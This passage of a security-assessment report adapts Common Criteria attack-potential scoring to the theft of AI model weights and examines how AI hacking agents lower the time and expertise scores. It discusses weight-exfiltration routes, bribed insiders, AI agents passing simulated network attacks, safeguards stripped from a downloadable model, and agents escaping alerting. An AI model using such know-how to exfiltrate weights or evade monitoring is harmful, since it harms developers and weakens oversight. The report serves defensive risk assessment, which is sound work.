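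The report also describes the rating scale in two ways. In one chapter, experts rated each vector from 1 to 5. In another, they rated feasibility on a binary scale, and the researchers combined the answers and converted the result to a five-point scale. With binary ratings, a score would depend on how many experts considered an attack feasible. If all 20 thought an attack was just feasible enough to count, it would get the highest score, even if each put its chance of success at 55%. The same attack would get a 3 on the 2024 scale.

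The findings suggest that some ratings are much higher than in 2024. The later experts rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, whereas the 2024 table gives amateurs a score of 1 for tampering with code that a company builds into its own software. The attacks may have become easier, the new experts may have judged them differently, or the two scales may not match. Insights are also easier to reach than weights because they sit on many developers' computers.

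Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much damage the theft of an insight would do. They note that some forecasts have tried to, and cite Romeo Dean's 2025 security forecast for the scenario project AI 2027. Estimating damage is separate from rating feasibility, much as impact and attack feasibility are separate in the car standard.

The experts' backgrounds also affected their views. Several with careers in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as shielding against leaked signals, was necessary or worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence community thought it essential against states. These views were about defences, but a similar split could explain some of the disagreement over the feasibility of attacks in 2024. If so, the averages depend on whom RAND invited. Suppose six intelligence experts rate an attack 4 and twelve others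 rate it 1. The average is 2, which places the defence at that attacker's security level. With three intelligence experts and fifteen others, the average is 1.5, and the defence's placement depends on which way the researchers round it.

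## Scoring weight-theft attacks with the Common Criteria table

Searches found no published work that scores the theft of model weights on the Common Criteria table. The scores below are therefore only illustrative. No expert panel has reviewed them, and other assessors could reasonably choose different levels.

Two published works come close to scoring weight theft with the Common Criteria table. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rates seven model extraction attacks, in which an attacker tries to reproduce a model instead of copying its files. It uses language models to score the attacks under CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating, another method for rating security flaws. Under OWASP, six attacks are high risk and one is critical. OWASP counts motive and damage along with skill, so these ratings don't show how much effort each attack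 takes.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats weight theft as a game. The attacker already controls the server that runs the model and tries to smuggle the weights out, and the defender tries to detect the theft. The game excludes side channels, uploads through a developer's laptop and physical theft. It also leaves out the effort of taking over the server, which an attack potential score would have to include.

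### Low and high scores for three attacks

RAND's attack vectors for non-updated software, side channels and bribes each cover many different attacks, so the table below gives a low and a high value for each factor, using points from the general Common Criteria table. As in RAND's study, the target is an average technology company, and an attack counts if it directly helps the thief get the weights.

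| Attack vector | Factor | Low | High | Reason for the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-updated software | Time | 0 | 4 | A tool is already public, or the attacker needs up to a month to write one |
| | Expertise | 3 | 6 | Running a tool takes a proficient person, writing one takes an expert |
| | Knowledge | 0 | 3 | Public information is enough, or the attacker needs documents shared under non-disclosure agreements |
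| | Access | 0 | 4 | Anyone can reach the system, or the attacker needs weeks inside the network |
| | Equipment | 0 | 4 | A simple script is enough, or the attack needs an extensive program |
| | **Total** | **3** | **21** | |
| Side channels | Time | 4 | 19 | A known technique needs adapting, or a new one takes over six months |
| | Expertise | 6 | 8 | One expert is enough, or the attack needs experts in different fields |
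| | Knowledge | 0 | 7 | The hardware is publicly documented, or the attacker needs internal designs |
| | Access | 1 | 10 | Less than a day of access is enough, or the attacker needs over a month near the hardware |
| | Equipment | 0 | 7 | An ordinary computer is enough, or the attack needs specially made instruments |
| | **Total** | **11** | **51** | |
| Bribes and cooperation | Time | 7 | 7 | Finding and persuading an employee takes up to two months |
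| | Expertise | 0 | 0 | The employee needs no special technical skill |
| | Knowledge | 0 | 11 | The employee's knowledge counts as given, or as a cost |
| | Access | 0 | 10 | The employee's access counts as given, or as a cost |
| | Equipment | 0 | 0 | The employee uses the company's own equipment |
| | **Total** | **7** | **28** | |

Attacks on non-updated software score from Basic to High, side-channel attacks from Enhanced-Basic to Beyond High, and bribes from Basic to Beyond High. These ranges overlap, so ranking the three vectors by effort requires choosing a specific attack from each.

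The side-channel range is wide because the term covers very different methods. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes attacks that only measure how long a model takes to run and others that need physical access to the hardware. At the low end of the range, one expert could succeed within a month. Yet RAND gives at most a 20% chance of success to OC3, which includes teams of ten professionals with several months.

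Both estimates could be right, because the points apply only if the weakness exists, while RAND's score includes the probability that it does. Timing measurements may reveal only a model's structure and complexity. In that case, an assessor who counts only attacks that recover the weights would have to discard the 11-point attack.

The high score for non-updated software includes points for time, expertise and equipment for writing the same program. ENISA tells smart-card evaluators to count complex, purpose-written software either as equipment or as time and expertise. Without the 4 points for equipment, the total would drop from 21 (High) to 17 (Moderate).

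The table also leaves out money and persuasion. A $10,000 bribe and a $10 million bribe score the same because no factor covers payments. Skill at recruiting people adds no points either, because the expertise factor covers only technical skill.

### The bribed employee

The two totals for bribery describe the same theft. If the rater takes the employee's knowledge and access as given, only the two months of recruiting earn points, and the total is 7. If the rater scores them as things the attacker must obtain, critical knowledge adds 11 points and difficult access adds 10, for a total of 28. The company would fail every AVA_VAN level with a total of 7 and meet the highest with 28.

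Precedents differ on whether inside help or authorised access should lower an attack's score. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) describes insiders as having legitimate knowledge of the system and access to it. WELMEC names the assumed attacker at the start of its worked examples, and an instrument's user scores 0 for access because they already have it. But ENISA gives 9 points for the most closely guarded chip designs because copying them would probably attract attention even with an insider's help. Breier and Hou give a car workshop 4 points for access because it has the car for only hours or days, even though it is authorised to have it.

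Assessors could settle this by agreeing to name the person who carries out the theft before giving any points. They would then give 0 for whatever that person already has through their job and full points for whatever the person still needs. In a bribery case, this person is the employee, and the outsider's work to recruit them counts as time, so the total is 7.

This avoids counting the same obstacle twice, since the outsider spends two months recruiting the employee for their knowledge and access. It also follows the Common Criteria rule that assessors take the lower total when one factor can substitute for another.

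The convention also gives an attack a higher score when a company restricts its staff's access. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to its full weights. Suppose the bribed employee can run the model but can't copy it. The employee then needs sensitive information from another team (7 points) and a few weeks of access to that team's systems (4), which brings the total to 18. If knowledge and access always added points, the total would be 28 with or without the restriction.

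A score of 7 still seems low for persuading somebody to betray their employer. Assessors could separately estimate the probability of finding a willing employee. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, does this for US military systems. A study found 83 confirmed cases of insiders passing on information between 1985 and 2017, in a workforce of two to three million. Bryant puts the chance that any one person is such an insider at about 1 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000 if nine out of ten are never caught. At the higher rate, if 50 people have access to an encryption key, there is a 0.05% chance that one of them would hand it over.

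This would probably be too low for weight theft. Bryant's figure is really a yearly rate, because 83 cases in 33 years is about 2.5 cases a year. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be an insider, while a state would concentrate on the few people who can copy the weights.

### From points to attacker classes

RAND rates each attack for five classes of attacker, but the Common Criteria table produces one total per attack. Assessors could convert that total into a rating for each class by setting a maximum for the class and treating the class as capable of any attack that scores no higher. Or they could set limits on each factor for each class, and rule out an attack for that class if it exceeds any of them.

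The maximum totals below match RAND's five classes to the five Common Criteria bands in order. The factor limits are a rough reading of RAND's definitions, and the limits for knowledge and access are the least certain.

| Class | Maximum total | Time limit | Expertise limit | Knowledge limit | Access limit | Equipment limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OC2 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
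| OC3 | 19 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| OC4 | 24 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| OC5 | 57 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Two attacks can each total 19 points but need different resources. One takes more than six months (19) and scores zero on every other factor. The other takes up to a week (1) and needs an expert (6), sensitive knowledge (7), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). If each class has a maximum total, OC3 is the weakest class that can carry out either attack. If each class has a limit on each factor instead, OC3 can carry out only the second attack, because the first exceeds its six-month limit.

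The next table applies both conversions to these attacks and to the earlier low and high scores. The last column gives the weakest class that RAND scores above 1.

| Attack | Total | Weakest class by maximum total | Weakest class by factor limits | Weakest class in RAND's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six months, nothing else | 19 | OC3 | OC4 | – |
| 1 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 4 | 19 | OC3 | OC3 | – |
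| Non-updated software, low | 3 | OC1 | OC1 | OC1 |
| Non-updated software, high | 21 | OC4 | OC3 | OC1 |
| Side channels, low | 11 | OC2 | OC2 | OC4 |
| Side channels, high | 51 | OC5 | OC4 | OC4 |
| Bribe, knowledge and access given | 7 | OC1 | OC3 | OC3 |
| Bribe, knowledge and access as costs | 28 | OC5 | OC4 | OC3 |

Factor limits give the same class as RAND in three of the six comparable rows, and maximum totals do so in one. This is weak evidence because the limits are only illustrative. The bribe scored at 7, for example, matches RAND's class only because two months of recruiting exceeds the time limit for OC2. If recruiting took less than a month, the factor limits would put the attack within OC2's reach.

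Maximum totals let an attacker offset a high score on one factor with low scores on the others. An OC2 attacker, with a maximum of 13, could supposedly get critical knowledge (11 points), which only a few people at the company have. Factor limits prevent this, but they allow OC3 an attack that needs 17, 8, 7, 4 and 7 points, or 43 in total. They also rate an attack that requires only patience as difficult, so an amateur who leaves a free program running for seven months would count as OC4.

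Factor limits still fit RAND's classes better, because RAND defines the classes by separate resources such as people, time and money. The limits also require only that the levels of each factor be in the right order, so they don't depend on whether adding the points is justified.

Both conversions produce a yes or no instead of RAND's chance of success. We can still use them to choose the security level at which a defence first becomes necessary, because RAND's rule for this depends only on whether a class scores above 1, but we can't use them to reproduce the rest of RAND's table.

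### The top of the scale

Common Criteria doesn't need to divide the band from 25 to 57 points, because a product that withstands every attack scoring below 25 meets the highest level. For weight theft, the band covers both the standard operations of leading states (OC4) and most of their top-priority operations (OC5).

Assessors could split the band, for example by raising OC3's maximum to 24 and assigning 25–39 to OC4 and 40–57 to OC5. The bribe scored at 28 would then fall under OC4 and the 51-point side-channel attack under OC5. But the new boundary would be arbitrary, and it wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the factor scores stop rising too early.

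RAND's largest OC4 operation has 100 people for a year. An OC5 operation could have 1,000 people for three years, or 30 times as much labour. Both get 19 points for time and 8 for expertise, and both can get the maximum for the other factors, so their factor limits in the table are identical.

New levels could separate them, such as more than three years, expertise well ahead of public knowledge, or equipment that costs over $10 million. ENISA's smart-card table provides a precedent, since it splits critical knowledge into two grades and gives the higher one 3 more points. But somebody would have to decide how many points each new level deserves.

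Bryant describes a way to derive such weights from expert opinion. Cyber test experts answered 45 questions, one for each combination of three characteristics of an attack and its target, and a regression turned their answers into a formula. An earlier version needed 720 questions, which was impractical. The general Common Criteria table has 2,560 combinations even without new levels, so experts could rate only a sample. Bryant cites research in which simple models based on experts' judgements outperformed the experts' direct estimates. But few experts have experience relevant to OC5, and RAND's experts disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones.

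It may be easier to keep the bands and record the estimated number of people, duration and budget next to the points. Assessors could compare these estimates directly with RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5.

### Thefts with several steps

A thief may have to get into the company's network and then copy the weights out. When an attack requires several steps, WELMEC combines their scores by taking the highest score for each factor. When the attacker can choose between steps, WELMEC uses the step with the lowest total score.

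Suppose the thief can get in either through non-updated software or with the help of a bribed employee:

| Step or combination | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter through non-updated software | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Enter with a bribed employee's help | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copy the weights out | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Bribe, then copying | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
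| Software, then copying | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

Under WELMEC's rules, the bribe is the lower-scoring way in, so the whole theft scores 21 (High). But the theft that starts with non-updated software scores only 18 (Moderate), because copying the weights already requires everything the software entry requires, while the bribe adds time. Assessors can avoid this error by combining the steps of each complete path before comparing the totals.

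Taking the maximum also means that getting in through the software adds nothing to the 18 points for copying, and five more steps of the same kind wouldn't either. But each step is another chance for the attack to fail or for the company to notice the thief. If each step succeeds unnoticed half the time, a two-step attack succeeds 25% of the time and a seven-step attack less than 1%.

Bryant multiplies probabilities in this way when an attack needs all its steps. The result is reliable only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For example, a thief who has taken over an administrator's account may find the next step easy. The thief may also be able to retry a failed step if nobody noticed the first attempt.

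Adding the points of both steps would give 27, but this counts the same expert and perhaps the same program twice. The theft is rated Moderate if assessors take the maximum and Beyond High if they add the points.

The time score is easier to correct, because assessors can add the durations before scoring them, as they do for security boxes. If getting in takes five days and copying takes four weeks, the total is 33 days, which scores 7 instead of 4, and the theft then scores 21. ENISA has smart-card evaluators score the whole attack path instead of each step, and the same approach would work here. Assessors could count each expert and tool once, judge access over the whole theft, and note how many separate chances the company has to detect it.

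When steps need skills or equipment from different fields, such as hardware and software, WELMEC adds the scores instead of taking the maximum. The total is capped at 8 for expertise and 9 for equipment. Two proficient people in different fields score 6 under WELMEC, the same as an expert, but only 3 under Common Criteria.

*Representation of Attacker Motivation in Software Risk Assessment Using Attack Probability Trees* (Esche, Grasso Toro and Thiel) uses the same rules but seems to apply the exception inconsistently. In its version of the taxi-fare attack, if the driver is highly motivated, finding the cable scores 2 for expertise and feeding in pulses with a needle scores 3, and the combined score is the higher of the two, 3. If the driver has little motivation, both steps score 6, but the combined score is 8, as if the steps needed expertise in different fields.

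Their example also shows that which path has the lowest score can depend on the assumed attacker. For the motivated driver, the needle scores 9 and installing an extra device scores 10. Low motivation raises the minimum scores for expertise and equipment, and the needle then scores 17 and the device 16.

### Attackers who already have the tools

RAND objects to judging a state's attack by its full cost, because states develop capabilities in advance and use them many times. A way to run code through the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but each additional attack that uses it costs the state far less. An attack potential score has the same problem if it includes months of development that the attacker finished years ago.

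The smart-card method is a partial answer because it scores identification and exploitation separately. Suppose experts in several fields need over a month, sensitive information and purpose-written software to develop an attack. On the smart-card table, identification scores 5 for time, 7 for expertise, 4 for knowledge and 5 for equipment, or 21 in total. Someone with the finished software needs less than a week, proficient skills and a standard computer, so exploitation scores 4 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment, or 8 in total.

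A smart card with a total of 29 would be rated as having Moderate resistance. A state that already has the software would need an effort closer to the 8 points for exploitation. Publishing the two subtotals would show how much of the apparent protection depends on the attacker starting from nothing.

The split between development and exploitation doesn't fit weight theft exactly, though. A model's weights are like a master key shared by all cards of a type, because a thief who has them doesn't need to steal them again. ENISA normally gives no exploitation points for obtaining such a key, so weight theft would score only the 21 development points.

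For weight theft, it would make more sense to separate work the attacker can reuse against other companies from work specific to the target company. The attacker can reuse the software and the skill needed to write it, but not sensitive information about the target's systems. In the example, a state that already had the software would still need that information, so its remaining effort would be 4 + 8 = 12 points.

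Assessors would still have to guess which tools a state has. The smart-card rule for mature techniques doesn't help, because certification bodies can't apply it to a tool they don't know exists. Assessors could at least make their assumption visible by giving two totals, one for an attacker who starts from nothing and one for an attacker who already has the tools. Factor limits deal with part of the problem because they are based on what a class of attacker can bring to an attack, rather than on the resources and effort this attack would take.

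### A specimen rating record

WELMEC's form for recording scores has columns for the attack, the five factors, the total and the justification, but none for the assumed attacker, the defences or the date. The record below adds all three. The attack is the theft described above, through software that had not been updated. The company and the estimates are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Attack path | An outsider enters the network through non-updated software and copies the weights out |
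| Attacker at the start | No account, no inside information and no help from an employee |
| Assumed defences | Multifactor authentication and commercial network protection, but no special limit on outgoing data |
| Time | 7: five days to get in and four weeks to copy the weights |
| Expertise | 6: one expert in attacks on networks |
| Knowledge | 0: the attacker can learn what is necessary after getting in |
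| Access | 4: about four weeks inside the network |
| Equipment | 4: an extensive attack program |
| Total | 21, High on the general Common Criteria table |
| Plausible range | 18 if copying takes three weeks, 27 if it takes five |
| Total with tools ready | 14: getting in takes less than a day, and the program earns no points |
| Weakest capable class | OC3 by factor limits |
| Evidence | Estimate only, with no test of the attack |
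| Separate first scores | Assessor A: 21; assessor B: 18, because B expected copying to take three weeks |
| Date | 7 October 2026 |
| Reasons to reassess | New defences, a different assumed attacker, or a newly published attack on similar systems |

The plausible range follows Bryant, who prefers ranges to single values because they show the assessor's uncertainty. The entry for evidence follows Breier and Hou, who distinguish whether resistance has been argued for, documented or demonstrated in a test. They also reopen a decision when the design or the assumed attackers change. The date matters because AI agents may reduce the time and expertise an attack needs.

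Separate first scores let readers see where the assessors disagreed before they discussed the attack. Here they can trace the difference to one estimate, the time needed for copying, and the company could test how quickly somebody can move that much data without setting off an alarm.

The result is sensitive to that estimate. If a limit on outgoing data extended copying from four weeks to five, access would count as difficult and score 10 instead of 4. The total would rise from 21 to 27, and the weakest class capable of the theft would change from OC3 to OC4. Yet one extra week is unlikely to stop a criminal group that can spend several months on a theft.

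## How AI agents change the time and expertise scores

RAND gave the same hacking exercises to people and later to an AI agent, and the results were very different. An *agent* here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the output and choose its next step.

### RAND's trial and retest

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the first test, a randomised controlled trial, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, commissioned the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete three simulated attacks. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

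AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer, which slowed them down.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

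The retest used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it changed two things at once. It is reasonable to infer from the simple prompts that a novice could now do the same, but the retest had no new participants and did not observe novices trying. One model also found and used an earlier model's progress, so not every solution started from scratch.

The exercises were also easier than real attacks. Each contained a weakness planted to be found, and nobody was defending the system. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents that had to search a whole domain instead of one specified target missed some of the weaknesses, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

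### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has tested longer attacks. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, in April 2026. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's American counterpart, add two more models:

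| Month (2026) | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 matters despite its low success rate because its developer planned to let anyone download it.

Unlike a defended network, The Last Ones gives the agent access from the start, contains a planted route to the goal, has nobody responding to the attack, and imposes no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*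 reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects credentials, and that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

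In a smaller exercise that hints at how detectable agents are, AISI used models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own cloud platform. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it as anomalous.

### From 22 points to 12

The document viewer from the section on the general table shows how much an agent could change a score. In the version where the specification is sensitive, an expert (6 points) needs three weeks (4) to build a malicious file, and the attack scores 22. If a layman with an agent could do the same work within a day, time and expertise would both score 0, and the total would fall to 12. That is two bands lower, so the viewer would meet only AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 instead of the first four levels.

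This illustrates an upper bound for the effect on those two factors. The tests support the 6-point fall in expertise more than the 4-point fall in time. The Last Ones represents twenty hours of expert work, which scores only 0 or 1 point for time, so an agent that solves it can't save more than 1 point. Zero Energy may be closer to a month of expert work, since the models had to develop new techniques, but the reported times are for the models, and measuring the saving would require a human time for the same network.

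Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes NCSC's account of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited weaknesses that weren't new. The AI tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks but gave the attackers no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. This supports lower scores for time but is weaker evidence about expertise.

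The effect can be larger under the car standard because its time score rises sharply at one month. The score for the earlier seven-week attack would fall from 27 points to 4 if a layman could do it in a day. The attack's feasibility would go from very low to high, and if the impact were severe, its risk would rise from 2 to 5.

### Is expertise the user's or the tool's?

A ready-made attack tool already lowers the expertise score of whoever runs it, so an agent's own skill shouldn't count as expertise. The assessor should base the score on how skilled the agent's user has to be.

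The expertise score for an attacker who uses an AI agent depends on the agent. A person who only types requests into a finished product, or runs a finished copy of someone else's attack software, may be a layman. Building software around a model to link the stages of an attack takes skill. Anthropic, which has disrupted attackers who used its models, finds that the most dangerous ones stand out by building such software. In one espionage campaign, it gave the attackers its maximum risk score even though they used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers.

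The smart-card table can record the difference in expertise between the builder of the agent software and the next user. The builder might count as an expert in identification (5 points) and the next user as a layman in exploitation (0). The general table would need two separate estimates.

A hacking contest offers some evidence that agents help less skilled people most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. The AI teams may have been better to begin with, though, because the two kinds of team registered separately and apparently were not randomly assigned.

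### Is a restricted model special equipment?

Some developers give their strongest models only to selected users. Common Criteria classes equipment under controlled distribution as bespoke, so on a literal reading such a model scores 7 points, more than the 4 for specialised equipment. The four versions below show how this choice changes the document viewer's score:

| | Expert without AI | Layman with agent and existing attack program | Layman with restricted model | Layman with public model that writes the program |
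|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Band | High | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | Basic |

In the last version, the agent also removes the 4 points for an extensive attack program, and the viewer fails every AVA_VAN level.

The extra points for a restricted model may not last long. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's estimate that recent downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Developers can't supervise downloaded copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. Crosley reports an Anthropic test in which a team with no experience of the task removed the safeguards from one downloadable model, GLM-5.3, for about $4,400. Other developers published versions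 without safeguards within days of GLM-5.3's release.

The score should also depend on who the attacker is. An outsider has to obtain a restricted model, but an employee of the company that makes it may already use it at work. Under the earlier convention for bribed employees, that person would get 0 points for access to the model. Insiders at AI companies are therefore a particular problem for any rating that relies on restricted access.

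### Does time mean hours on the clock or labour?

GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. On the general table, the older model scores 1 point for time and the newer one scores 0. The rule for security boxes divides unattended computer time by three, which gives about 14 and 5 working hours. That is still more than one working day for the older model and less than one for the newer.

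The two readings give different scores for longer attacks. If an agent works unattended for two months and its user spends an hour on it, the attack scores 7 points when assessors count clock time and 0 when they count the user's labour. Clock time is the better basis for the score because it determines how long the defender has to notice the attack, install an update or change a key. Assessors can record labour and computing cost separately. RAND's attacker classes specify people and budgets, so a reader would need both figures to tell which class has enough people and money for the attack.

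Failed attempts add to the time an attack takes. GlobalPlatform's rule for guessing passwords counts the time needed for a 50% chance of success, and assessors could apply it to agents. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts needs one try to pass 50%, and one that succeeds in 3 of 10 needs two. Kimi K3, which succeeded in 1 of 10, would need seven. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the defender doesn't react to failures, which is doubtful on a monitored network.

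### Access and secret knowledge

Agents can plausibly lower the scores for time and expertise, and for equipment that consists of software. They also have some effect on access and secret design knowledge.

All the exercises described here took place on computers or simulated networks, so they provide no evidence that an agent helps anyone get into a building or open a chip. A faster attack may still need less access. If an agent cuts the time inside a network from three weeks to a few hours, access becomes easy instead of moderate and its score falls from 4 to 1. But in the weight theft scored in the previous section, copying the files took four of the nearly five weeks, and an agent can't speed that up if the network limits outgoing data. An agent that sets off alarms could also make the attack harder, because the defender would cut off its access sooner.

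Keeping a product's design secret protects it less than it seems to. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models can now solve challenges that involve reverse engineering custom network protocols and analysing purpose-built cryptography, which means working out a secret design from the product's behaviour. In one AISI test that Crosley describes, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering challenge in about 10 minutes for $1.73, while an expert had taken roughly 12 hours.

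With AI agents, attackers may no longer need secret knowledge, even though it hasn't become easier to steal. Suppose an expert without the document viewer's specification would need four months to work out the file format. That route scores 13 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 24, so the 22-point route with the specification sets the rating. If a layman's agent could work out the format in two weeks, the route without the specification would score 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7. That is lower than the 12-point route, so keeping the specification secret would add nothing to the score.

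An agent can do this only if it has something to examine, such as a copy of the program or its network traffic. It can't deduce a well-chosen password or a random key from the design. Assessors should therefore distinguish between secrets that an attacker could reconstruct and secrets that an attacker would have to steal.

### Risk models based on benchmarks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) connect AI test results to risk more formally. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly damage. In an invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, so the expected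 damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised the success rate to 8%, the expected damage would be $16 million.

They first estimate these values without AI. Experts then estimate how the values would change if an AI model reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. Each estimate has a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk.

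Unlike a single attack potential score, the method shows how much of an estimate is due to AI and how uncertain the experts are. It also includes the number of attackers, which matters if agents make attacks cheap. The link between a benchmark score and a real attack is still a matter of judgement. Nine experts estimated it for one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

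The human experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. They also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted a smaller effect from AI than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that there is little data on actual harm for checking such models.

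Rodriguez and colleagues use a method that is closer to attack potential. They identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and estimate how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. An assessor could use the same approach to decide which parts of an attack path to test with an agent.

Once experts have linked benchmark scores to risk, they can reuse that link for each new model without meeting again. But the link stops being informative once models solve every task in the benchmark. Sperisen and colleagues think exercises like theirs may be close to that point. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

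### When to score again

Ratings that depend on AI capabilities can go out of date within months. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, found that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. By December, two models were completing Zero Energy every time. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, and the next models exceeded that trend.

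A published attack can suddenly lower a score, as happened with the broken chips, but agents can lower many scores at once without anyone publishing a new attack. The record for each score should therefore include the model and its version, the software around it, the user's assumed skill and whether safeguards were on, as well as the date. The version matters because Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in ten attempts to 6 without a new release.

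Some events should lead assessors to reopen a score before its next planned review:

| Event | Factors to check |
|---|---|
| A model completes a test that resembles the attack path | Time, expertise |
| A developer updates a model, or somebody publishes better agent software | Time, expertise |
| A restricted model becomes public, or a downloadable one matches it | Equipment |
| An agent reconstructs a similar confidential design | Knowledge |
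| The company changes how it detects or limits intruders | Access, time |

Official warnings can also be triggers. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

Assessors should also give each score an expiry date in case nobody notices one of these events. If a score includes points for a restricted model, a review after four months seems reasonable, because AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months.
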